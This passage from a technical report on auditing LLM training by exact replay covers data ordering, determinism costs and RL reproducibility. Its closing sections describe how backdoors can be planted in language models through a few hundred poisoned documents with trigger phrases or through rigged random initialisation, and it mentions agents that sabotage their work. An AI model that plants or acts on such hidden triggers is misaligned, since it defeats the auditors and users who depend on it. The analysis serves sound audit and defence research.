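If a developer doesn't commit to the training record before training, it could write the record afterwards to suit the result. It could leave out an embarrassing document and rely on the difference in weights falling within the auditor's tolerance. The timing of the commitment matters a good deal for an approximate check, but less for an exact replay, where a false record would have to reproduce every bit of the weights. An early commitment also makes it harder to train models from many seeds and publish the best one, although a developer could still commit to several records and reveal only one.

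Developers don't always know in advance what data they will train on. In a retrospective on their model with eight billion weights, Marin's developers write that its training phases "were not planned in advance". They chose data as schedules changed and new datasets appeared. One late phase, from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens, used some datasets that had come out only since their previous attempt at such a phase. They therefore could not have committed to all the data on the first day. But they could have published a new hash of the data before each phase, which would have protected outsiders almost as well because the text would still have been fixed before any training step used it.

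### How Open-1B rebuilds a batch

Open-1B goes furthest in tying its data to its training steps. Its text forms one long sequence that depends only on the seed and the manifests. Donaghy and colleagues use three random number generators to build it:

1. The mixing generator chooses which of the four sources will supply the next document. It depends only on the training seed.
2. The shard generator puts each source's shards, the files that together make up the source, in a random order. It depends on the seed, the source's name and the epoch, which is the number of the current pass through that source.
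3. The document generator shuffles the documents within each shard. It depends on the same three values and the shard.

Suppose the mixing generator chooses web, then code, then web again. If the web source starts with its second shard, whose documents are in the order C, A, B, the text begins with document C, then a code document, then document A. The number of GPUs does not affect this order.

The code uses SHA-256 to turn the source's name into a starting number for the random number generator. Python, which most training code uses, has a built-in function for this, but it gives a different number for the same name each time the program starts. With that function, a restart would have changed the order of the shards, and no auditor could have recovered the original order.

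The sources have documents of very different lengths, so choosing each source in proportion to its share of the tokens would produce far too much text from the source with the longest documents. The mixing generator therefore divides each source's share by its average document length. Rescaled to add up to 100%, this gives the following chances:

| Source | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document | Chance of supplying the next document |
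|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (web pages) | 66.7% | 1,252 | 72.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 13.3% | 1,005 | 17.9% |
| The Stack v2 (code) | 12.0% | 1,978 | 8.2% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (science and mathematics) | 8.0% | 6,743 | 1.6% |

The code then joins the documents, adding a separator token after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model takes the first 4,096 tokens of each window as input and learns to predict the token after each one, so each window needs one extra token.

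A fixed schedule assigns the windows to training steps. It implies that the first 1,272 steps read 768 windows each and that later steps read 1,152, until the batch doubles for the last tenth of the run. If the numbering starts at 0, the first window of step 30,001 is number

1,272 × 768 + 28,728 × 1,152 = 34,071,552

The cluster assigns each of the step's 1,152 windows to a GPU by the remainder when the window's number is divided by 48. GPU 0 takes the 24 windows with no remainder, starting with 34,071,552 and 34,071,600. Under the same rule, an auditor with one GPU reads all 1,152 windows in order.

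Because documents vary in length, the auditor can't find the window's text from its number alone and would have to repeat every random choice since the start of the run. To avoid this, the code saves a small record of its position, containing the number of documents read from each source, the epoch for each source, the exact state of the mixing generator and any tokens left over from the last window. The audit tool can then start from that record.

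The published hashes cover the text too, so if the developer had added an undisclosed document to a step, an auditor who rebuilt the batch from the manifests would get a different hash. But each hash also covers the weights and gradients, so auditors need to replay the step to check the text. A separate hash for each batch would let volunteers check the whole data order on ordinary computers without training anything. That would show only that the log agrees with the manifests, and auditors would still need replays to show that the weights came from those batches.

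Donaghy and colleagues don't say what the manifests contain or whether they published them before training. This matters less than it would for a model that allows only approximate checks, because they also published the full dataset and auditors can replay each step exactly.

The published corpus contains about 450 billion tokens, but Open-1B's training run stopped after 400 billion, so it used 89% of each source. To tell whether the model trained on a particular document in the corpus, an outsider has to work out where the document falls in the training sequence.

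### What the audit takes as given

The audit of Open-1B starts from four public corpora that other groups had built. Donaghy and colleagues relied on those groups to remove poor text and duplicates, and added only three filters. The filters dropped empty documents, kept web pages with an educational score of at least 3 in FineWeb-Edu, and kept permissively licensed code files of up to one megabyte in The Stack v2.

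Auditors of Open-1B don't repeat the earlier work of building DCLM-Baseline, so they can't confirm where its documents came from or how the maintainers chose them. If the maintainers had added a few thousand documents that never appeared on the web, those documents would be in the manifests and every hash would match. This limit doesn't weaken the claim that the weights came from the published data, and outsiders can read the documents themselves.

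The same limit applies to duplicates. Donaghy and colleagues did not remove pages that appear in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Each document appears at most once in the training sequence, but the sequence may contain nearly identical text twice.

### Finding the batch at step n in other releases

OLMo's loader also gives the same batches on any number of GPUs. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows that the loader numbers the sequences in the dataset and shuffles the numbers with a generator that starts from the seed plus the epoch. It then cuts the shuffled list into batches for the whole cluster before dividing each batch among the GPUs. With eight sequences, batches of four and the shuffled order 5, 2, 7, 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, the first step always reads sequences 5, 2, 7 and 0. With two GPUs, one would take 5 and 7 and the other 2 and 0. With four, each would take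 one sequence.

A reader with the right seed, epoch and files can therefore use the loader to retrieve any batch by number. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did something close to this when they ran OLMo 2's loader to recover the text for their comparison with Apertus. The reader also needs the version of the loader used in training, because the shuffling logic can change. Ai2's code has a version number, with a note to raise it whenever that happens. The batch size matters too, because the loader skips any sequences at the end of an epoch that don't fill a batch, and a developer can change the batch size partway through training.

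Every OLMo-core checkpoint stores the seed, the epoch, the position and a fingerprint of the dataset. When a run resumes, the loader compares fingerprints and stops with an error if they differ, unless the user has told it to continue. This protects against accidental changes to the data but may be weak against fraud, depending on what goes into the fingerprint. MaxText, a Google training library with its own loader for OLMo's files, hashes the files' paths, their token counts, the name of the tokenizer and the sequence length, but not the tokens themselves. A developer could therefore replace a document with another that has the same number of tokens without changing the fingerprint. Renaming a file would change the fingerprint even if the file's contents stayed the same.

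MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline* describes a neater solution, in which the record at step k depends only on the seed, the shard and k, so the checkpoint doesn't have to store a position. This works because OLMo's files already contain tokens, which the software cuts into sequences of equal length. Open-1B's training code chooses whole documents as it runs, so it has to keep track of its position.

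To check Olmo 3, a reader needs the right files as well as the right loader. After the main training, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on about 100 billion tokens sampled from a pool of 2.19 trillion. The sample contains about 236 million of the pool's roughly 2.5 billion documents, so most of the pool was never used for training. Ai2 released both the pool and the sample. With only the pool, and without the sampling code and its seed, a reader could hardly tell which documents were used in that stage.

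Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training corpus that match a model's answer. A match shows that the corpus contains the passage, but linking the passage to a particular training step also requires knowing the order in which the data loader supplied the data.

Pythia is simpler to check because its developers published the tokens and a script that rebuilds every batch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also ran their memory test on its larger models and found independent evidence that the published order of the data is right, though the test wouldn't detect a few replaced documents.

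Some releases let readers recover the training documents but not the batches. Open Athena's *Snowball Hugging Face row replay* identifies the training documents for a run called Snowball by their file and row in a fixed version of a public dataset. A reader can use it to fetch about 11.2 billion of the 11.7 billion documents, or between 90% and 93% of the tokens. The rest are missing mainly because the developers transformed the text or because it never had a public source on Hugging Face. Open Athena warns that the list doesn't prove which tokens each training step read. Proving that would also require the exact tokenizer, the clean-up of each document, the shuffle, the rounding of the mixing weights, and the state of the data sampler at each checkpoint and restart.

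| Release | What sets the order | Can a reader rebuild the batch at step n? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | The seed and the manifests | Yes, on any supported machine | Donaghy and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | The seed, the epoch and the token files | Yes, with the loader version and settings from the run | OLMo-core |
| Pythia | A fixed order of published tokens | Yes, with the published script | Biderman and colleagues |
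| Snowball | Sampler settings that the developers recovered | No, only the documents behind most of the tokens | Open Athena |

Rebuilding a batch shows what a step should have read, and only a replay can test whether it did.

### Data that nobody may republish

A hospital that must keep its patient records private can still publish hashes of the records it trained a model on. It could then let an auditor replay training steps on its premises, and outsiders would know that a second auditor, years later, had used the same files. The hospital would have to add a random string to each record before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible phone number, for example, and look for a match.

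Authors who want to know whether a developer used their work would find file hashes less useful than the rolling hashes that Liu and Sharma record. The hash of an author's file would match only if the developer had stored the text in exactly the same form, down to the spaces.

Open Athena points to other people's copies of the datasets, so it doesn't have to republish them. It keeps no copies of its own, and the maintainers may delete the datasets or restrict access. Open Athena checked that every file was present and had the expected length, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the contents are the same.

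### Removing documents after release

A developer may have to withdraw some of its published data, for example after a privacy complaint. The hash of the changed file then no longer matches the one in the manifest. In a design like Open-1B's, removing one document also changes the order in which its shard is shuffled and shifts the starting point of every later window. An auditor who used the corrected corpus would therefore get the wrong batch at every later step.

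If a document is missing from the published data, the developer can limit the disruption by leaving a placeholder that records its position, length and hash. The other documents then keep their positions, and the auditor lacks data only for the steps that read the missing text. But the auditor can't compute the weights those steps produce, so the replay has to stop there and start again at the next published checkpoint.

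When checkpoints are 100 steps apart, removing a small fraction of the documents can block a large part of the audit. Suppose the developer withdraws 1,000 documents, about three in every million in the corpus, that were used at random points in Open-1B's 80,957 training steps. On average, auditors could no longer replay about 43% of the steps from the published checkpoints.

Saving an extra checkpoint straight after each gap would reduce the steps that can no longer be checked to about 1,000, or 1.2% of the run. At roughly 16 gigabytes each, the extra checkpoints would take up 16 terabytes, slightly more than all the existing ones. Before deleting the documents, the developer could produce these checkpoints by replaying the affected stretches. It could also ask independent auditors to check the affected steps before the deletion and publish their results, since nobody will be able to repeat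 the checks later without an old copy of the data.

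## What would exact repeatability cost for larger models?

An auditor with the right data still has to repeat the arithmetic, and how much exact repetition slows training depends on which machines must produce identical results. Training is slightly slower when it must produce the same bits twice on one cluster. Open-1B's training was several times slower because it had to produce the same bits on any vendor's chips, and everyone who audits the model faces the same slowdown.

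### What Open-1B paid

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with standard PyTorch on the same architecture, recipe and text. They measured the speed in thousands of tokens per second, with hashing switched off:

| Machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's lead over 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
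| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

On one machine, the 16-bit version of RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch.

The 5.2 figure is closest to the real run, but it understates the slowdown from RepOps because the machines exchanged gradients over a slow network. On six machines, PyTorch reached only 66% of six times its single-machine speed. RepOps reached 86% because it spends so long on arithmetic that the network matters less. On a cluster with a faster network, the slowdown would probably be closer to 6.8.

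Hashing adds about 6 seconds to a typical step, for a total of 28. With hashing on, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times fewer than PyTorch without hashing. At PyTorch's speed, the whole run would have taken about four days instead of 27.8. The usual "five times slower" figure is lower because it excludes hashing.

The hashing should be the easiest part to speed up. It ran on CPUs, so the GPUs had to copy everything out first. Donaghy and colleagues plan to move it onto the GPUs and expect this to remove nearly all of the 6 seconds. A developer could also hash only every tenth step, but would then locate a mismatch less precisely.

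Adding up gradients between machines in a fixed order takes little extra time with two machines but much more with six. For one 804-megabyte share of the gradient, NVIDIA's communication library took about 0.5 seconds on two machines and 0.8 on six, while the fixed order took 0.55 and 2.8. The fixed order sends the whole share in every round of pairing, and the number of rounds grows with the cluster, from one for two machines to seven for 128. Six machines also need extra rounds to bring in the last pair. NVIDIA's library passes small pieces around a ring, so its time grows much less. A much larger run would need a fixed order that also sends pieces, as Open-1B's already does inside each machine.

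### Why Verde's slowdown was smaller

In its earlier Verde experiments, Gensyn found that the same library added only 67% to the training time of a Llama model with about a billion weights. Open-1B is similar in size, so size does not explain the gap. Verde compared the library with PyTorch's ordinary operations, using 32-bit numbers for both on a single A100, whereas the baseline for Open-1B was 16-bit PyTorch on the newer H100, with a compiler that merges operations to save time.

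The number format probably matters most. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) that an NVIDIA GPU's ordinary cores follow the floating-point standard, so a single multiply-add gives the same bits on every generation of chip. The tensor cores are much faster, but their rounding differs between generations. Software that must give the same bits on every generation therefore has to run its floating-point arithmetic on the ordinary cores, while standard 16-bit software can take full advantage of the tensor cores.

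An expensive chip loses much of its advantage when its tensor cores go unused. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix operations that use only the ordinary cores. When they ran finished models with these operations, most layers were faster on an L40S than on an H100, which has a lower peak speed on its ordinary cores.

Open-1B recovers some of the lost speed by using 8-bit integers, which can run safely on the tensor cores. This made RepOps about 1.8 times faster than its 16-bit version. Verde's 67% is a fair measure of how much a fixed order slows 32-bit arithmetic, but a poor guide to how much speed a developer would lose.

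### What an audit would cost

Open-1B's training run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, equivalent to about 3.7 years on one H100. At the two dollars per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, the run would cost roughly $64,000. Repeating the whole run once would cost an auditor about the same, since the auditor has to use the same slow library.

A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 GPUs, or about 22 minutes of H100 time. In the last tenth of the run, where the batch was twice as large, a step took about 38 minutes of H100 time. A single H100 might take somewhat less time because it does not wait for a network, but an auditor's laptop would take longer.

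The published checkpoints are a hundred steps apart, so reaching and checking a randomly chosen step means computing about 50 steps on average, which takes about 19 hours on an H100. Publishing the state after every step would avoid this but would require about 1.3 petabytes of storage.

The sensible unit of work is a whole stretch between checkpoints, because the auditor can compare every published hash along the way. The run has 810 stretches, and each takes an H100 about 40 hours on average. This table assumes that one step in the whole run is false:

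| What auditors replay | H100 time | Cost | Chance of finding the false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 stretches (1%) | 320 hours | $640 | 1% |
| 81 stretches (10%) | 3,200 hours | $6,400 | 10% |
| All 810, from a shared list | 32,000 hours | $64,000 | 100% |
| Random stretches until none remains | About 230,000 hours | About $470,000 | 100% |

The last row is expensive because volunteers who choose at random keep repeating each other's work. After 810 random choices, about 37% of the stretches would still be unchecked. In general, covering N items by random choice takes about

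N × (ln N + 0.58)

choices on average. For 810 stretches that is about 5,900. If volunteers could pick single steps, covering all 80,957 would take about 960,000 replays, twelve times as many as a list would need. The collective audit therefore depends on somebody keeping a list of who has checked what. With a list, 810 people with an H100 each could finish in under three days, even allowing for the longer stretches at the end. Giving every stretch to three unconnected volunteers, as a defence against false reports, would cost about $190,000.

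These are modest sums for a university or a regulator. But the bill grows with the model.

### A model twenty times larger

Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million. If reproducible arithmetic slowed it by the same 5.2 to 6.8 times, the run would take between ten months and a little over a year and cost $14 million to $19 million. A full audit would cost the same amount again.

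This estimate is crude. Gensyn found that the overhead of RepOps shrinks as matrices grow, which favours larger models. But 8-bit training was a compromise, and nobody has shown that it works in this form at 32 billion weights. At the 16-bit ratio of 12.2, the cost would be over $33 million.

Memory is another obstacle. In Open-1B's formats, a checkpoint with 32 billion weights would take up 320 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Open-1B, and 810 such checkpoints would take up about 260 terabytes. Gensyn could not train even an eight-billion-weight model in 32 bits on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. An auditor with one graphics card would have to keep most of the model on disk and load it a layer at a time, which is possible but slow.

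### Repeatable training on one cluster

Developers of large models already accept the overhead of a weaker kind of exact repeatability because it helps them find faults. If the loss suddenly rises in the third week of a deterministic run, engineers can go back to the last checkpoint, repeat the same steps and reproduce the failure, then change one thing at a time. If the repeat gives different bits, they have reason to suspect a faulty chip. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, states that the industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice. The paper offers no survey to support this, but ByteDance trains large models itself.

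The slowdown comes from computing the gradient through attention. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for this calculation, divides it among the GPU's processors, and each processor contributes to the total for every block of text. The normal mode combines these contributions with atomic additions, whose order varies. The deterministic mode makes the processors take turns, and the waiting cuts the calculation's speed by up to 37.9%.

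Qiang and colleagues found that most of the waiting comes from a poor schedule and not from the fixed order itself. Suppose three processors must each contribute to the totals for blocks A, B and C. If all three start with A, two of them have to wait. They can instead work like this:

| | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A | B | C |
| Round 2 | B | C | A |
| Round 3 | C | A | B |

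The order of additions is fixed, and no two processors ever add to the same total at once. Block A, for example, always receives its contributions from processors 1, 3 and 2, in that order. Language models need a more complicated version, because each token draws only on earlier ones, which leaves some processors with far more work than others. This version gives each processor one long task and one short one.

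Their schedules made the attention gradient up to 1.28 times faster than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Complete language model layers, which include other arithmetic, ran 2% to 10% faster, and the team reports similar gains from internal training on thousands of GPUs. They think determinism adds little overhead in the rest of the model because, with large batches, a GPU can stay busy computing many entries of a matrix product at once and rarely needs to split a single sum.

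Other work also suggests that a fixed order costs little on one type of chip. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler so that GPU programs always add numbers in a balanced tree, and 19 of the 27 programs they tested ran within 10% of their speed with no fixed order. They also describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its DeepSeek-V4 model deterministic:

- DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's closed matrix library with its own.
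- Each processor adds its part of the gradient into a separate buffer, and the program then adds the buffers in a fixed order.
- DeepSeek's compiler no longer rearranges arithmetic for speed by default.

DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard method in most major cases.

So the order of addition explains little of Open-1B's slowdown. Most of it probably comes from requiring results to match bit for bit on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, which rules out each chip's fastest floating-point circuits.

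### What determinism on one cluster offers outsiders

Even if training is deterministic on the developer's machines, outsiders can use that to check the weights only if they can reproduce those machines. They need the same type of GPU, the same software versions and, unless the developer has fixed the order of sums across GPUs, the same number of GPUs arranged in the same way. Qiang and colleagues tested on one type of chip, and in their model the schedule has as many parts as the chip has processors. A chip with fewer processors would have to follow an order designed for a different machine. Outsiders would also need the developer's own libraries and, above all, its training data. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but outsiders can't repeat the training with the weights alone.

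For a fully open release, though, this could be good value. If Olmo 3's largest model had been trained deterministically, an auditor could rent the same chips in the same arrangement and replay 1% of the run for about $28,000, assuming determinism slowed it only slightly. The developer would not have had to spend an extra $11 million or more on reproducible arithmetic. A mismatch would be strong evidence, because hardware differences could no longer explain it.

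The auditor would still have to find a thousand matching chips at once. A developer could avoid this by using Open-1B's data order and its fixed sums across machines while keeping NVIDIA's fast arithmetic. One GPU of the right type could then work through the whole cluster's computation for a step. The fixed sums between machines took about 2.6 seconds of Open-1B's 28-second step, so most of the time RepOps adds comes from other operations.

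Such an audit is possible only for a limited time, because cloud companies retire old chips and a driver update can change the last bits of a result. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the matrix multiplication in NVIDIA's closed library as open code that matches it bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, apart from one bug they found in the original. That would help auditors whose copy of the library no longer runs. Once the chips are gone, auditors would have only slow imitations like *Hawkeye*. Anyone who wants to check a model ten years after its release, or who doesn't want to rely on one manufacturer, still needs something like RepOps.

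### When the model writes its own training data

Exact repeatability takes more work with reinforcement learning, because an auditor also has to confirm that the model wrote the answers it trained on. Suppose the software picks the next word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses "yes" if the number is below the probability of "yes". If the draw is 0.6000 and two computers calculate that probability as 0.6001 and 0.5999, one writes "yes" and the other doesn't, and everything after that word may differ too.

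These differences arise even on a single GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the operations a language model uses to predict text are all deterministic, yet a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this happens because a server handles each request in a batch with whatever others have arrived, and the batch size changes how the GPU divides its sums. This matters less in ordinary training, where the batch size is part of the recipe, than in reinforcement learning, where it can change as some answers finish before others.

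Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the operations so that the order of each request's sums no longer depends on the batch. Yang and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both put the loss in matrix multiplication speed at about 20%. A whole task can slow down more. In one test, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds, according to a forum post summarising *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

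In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured a 10% to 33% slowdown in text generation when a model with eight billion weights used operations of this kind. They also found that the operations were not enough for exact repeatability, because developers usually split the model over a different number of GPUs for generating answers than for training, which changes how the sums are grouped. They therefore add numbers in pairs everywhere, so that one GPU follows the same tree of additions as two, four or eight GPUs.

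They tested this by running each prompt with twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, standard software produced a different answer for every combination. The batch fix alone reduced this to about eight different answers per prompt, and adding the tree reduced it to one. Together, the two changes made generation 22% to 63% slower. The researchers had not yet optimised their code, so the slowdown may shrink.

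Developers have a reason to want exact repeatability even if they don't care about audits. The calculation in reinforcement learning assumes that the training program assigns the same probabilities as the program that wrote the answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on school mathematics, it solved 60% of the problems with standard software, 68% with the batch remedy and 73% once the probabilities matched exactly. This is one small experiment, but if the gain holds for larger models, it would partly offset the drawbacks of exact repeatability.

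It would also make the audit cheaper. A model normally writes one token at a time, but it can calculate the probabilities for every token of a finished answer in one pass. If the two programs agree bit for bit, an auditor could run that pass on each recorded answer, apply the published random numbers, and confirm that they produce the recorded words. If another model grades the answers, the auditor would also need to repeat the grading.

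All of this assumes the same type of GPU. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on two types but do not report whether the answers matched between them. Cooper and colleagues compared an A100, an L40S and an H100. With standard 16-bit software, the answers differed between chips on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test, even though the model always picked the most likely word. Their rewritten operations for the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave identical bits on all three chips. With these operations, only one problem across twelve tests had a different answer on different chips. They traced the difference to the attention code, which they had not rewritten.

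The test found one difference in about 380,000 tokens. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run that generated a billion tokens would contain roughly 2,600 places where an auditor's chip chose a different token. Calculating with more digits would not eliminate these differences, since Cooper and colleagues found that making the noise ten times smaller makes them only about ten times rarer. Until the attention code also gives identical results on different chips, an auditor with different hardware can replay the updates from the recorded answers, but would sometimes find a token in those answers that the model would not have chosen on that hardware.

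## What would an exact match show about safety?

Suppose volunteers finish the audit of Open-1B. They regenerate the starting weights from the seed, replay all 80,957 steps on their own machines, and compare the last checkpoint with the released file, and every hash matches. Nobody could then reasonably doubt the developers' account of pretraining, but a user who wants to know whether the model is safe would still have to do most of the work of finding out.

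An auditor who gets an exact match knows exactly which text the model read, but nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour by reading its training text. Donaghy and colleagues are right that an audit does not remove biases from a model, but they claim too much when they add that it lets the auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

| Possible problem | Does a full match rule it out? | What else could reveal it |
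|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited the weights after training | Yes | – |
| Somebody changed the weights or optimizer state during training | Yes | – |
| The developer used extra steps or undisclosed text | Yes | – |
| The published text contains poisoned documents | No | Searching the text |
| The published code contains a bug or a trap | No | Reading the code |
| The arithmetic library contains a bug or a trap | No | A second, independent version of the library |
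| A later training stage added something | No | A record of that stage |
| The developer picked convenient random numbers | Partly | Knowing how it chose the seed |
| The model learned harmful behaviour from ordinary text | No | Testing the finished model |

### Poison in the published text

A developer who wants a backdoor can put it in the published data. The developer and the auditors then train on the same poisoned text, so every hash matches. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion.

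Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less is enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and the others on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

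To test this, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity. A rise of more than 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

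Open-1B was trained on about 295 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be one in 1.2 million. Souly and colleagues did not test training sets as large as Open-1B's 400 billion tokens, so applying their figure of 250 here is an extrapolation, though their results give no reason to expect that many more would be needed.

The same team tried a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway checkpoint. This was possible because Pythia's developers had published the optimizer state. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the text. When the researchers trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

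The researchers chose gibberish and language switching, which are crude behaviours, because they could measure them during pretraining. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. They also did not try subtler behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages its work in particular circumstances. Training a model to do that might take many more documents, but even ten times as many would be one in 120,000 of the documents Open-1B was trained on.

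People other than the developer could also poison the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that vandals could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, and calculate that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, the training text for the first OLMo models. That is over a thousand times the share of poisoned data that worked on the 13-billion-weight models.

### Faults that a replay repeats

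An exact replay also reproduces mistakes. In an earlier version of the Open-1B run, the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to their 8-bit attention code, which returned a gradient of exactly zero for one of its inputs. Another group of weights grew steadily to compensate. The developers corrected the code and removed those weights from the design. If they had published the faulty run instead, an auditor using the same library would have computed the same zeros, and every hash would have matched.

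A deliberate trap would also pass an exact-match check. Training code often contains rules that apply only in rare cases. Open-1B's code, for example, skips five updates whenever the gradient becomes unusually large, which happened only twice in the run, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. That rule is a sensible safeguard, but a dishonest developer could write a similar-looking one that raises the learning rate whenever a certain phrase appears in the batch. Auditors rerunning the code would apply the rule without noticing it.

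However, someone reading the code could find such a rule, and programmers have long experience reviewing code. They cannot review RepOps this way while it remains proprietary.

The match also covers only the stages in the record, and Open-1B's record ends with pretraining. A company could then train the verified base model into an assistant on any data. Souly and colleagues showed how this could go wrong by training an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned assistant scored about as well on standard tests as one trained without poison. To check an assistant built on Open-1B, outsiders would therefore need the data and hashes from its later training, and would have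 to replay that training too.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

A developer who follows the published code and data exactly may still be able to choose the randomness used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some simple learning methods, this choice is enough to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

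In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might secretly know how to adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

One way to build such a backdoor is to add a small circuit that checks the input for a secret digital signature. Someone who can only query the model will not find the backdoor, but an auditor with the published code and weights would see a circuit that is not in the recipe.

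The other construction leaves the recipe alone. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The developer draws the hidden layer's numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and for an input x the answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

A dishonest developer draws the gᵢ from a rigged distribution with a secret vector k, chosen so that every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves each cosine by some whole turns and a half turn, which reverses its sign. Suppose there are two hidden units, with output weights 1 and 2, and an input puts their cosines at 0.10 and 0.30 of a turn. The sum is

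0.809 + 2 × (−0.309) = 0.191

and the model answers yes. Adding k moves the cosines by, say, 3.5 and 1.5 turns, so the sum becomes −0.809 + 2 × 0.309 = −0.191, and the model answers no.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and shows that a program that could detect the rigged numbers would also solve them. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

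A second result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes this guarantee as weaker because a test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, but not fast enough to meet the usual cryptographic standard.

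In these results, the developer did run the published algorithm on the published data, so replay would not reveal the problem. A proof of training would not help either, unless it also covered how the developer drew the random numbers.

Anyone who sees the same input with and without the Fourier backdoor's key can subtract one from the other to get the key and reuse it. The larger limitation is that training never changes the rigged layer. In most neural networks, gradient descent changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training.

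*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many trained layers, but still needs a fixed first layer, which must be random and compress the input. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Unlike in the loan example, adding the secret vector changes the input but leaves the output almost the same, so the model treats two different pictures as one. For large enough networks, even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones.

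The researchers tested the first layer on its own, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. Adding the secret vector changed the output by less than 10⁻⁹, while the smallest change found by any of three search algorithms was 0.03 to 0.13. They also suggest a legitimate use, in which a developer reveals the secret vector to prove that it trained the model. This would identify whoever chose the random numbers, but would show nothing about the training data.

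None of these theorems covers transformers as developers train them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but only if the developer adds a step after training to make the network unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical and note that the honest models must go through the same step. In a fully open release, the step would appear in the code, and readers would have good reason to ask what it was for. Nobody has proved or ruled out that a backdoor of this kind is possible in a model like Open-1B.

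### Who picks the seed

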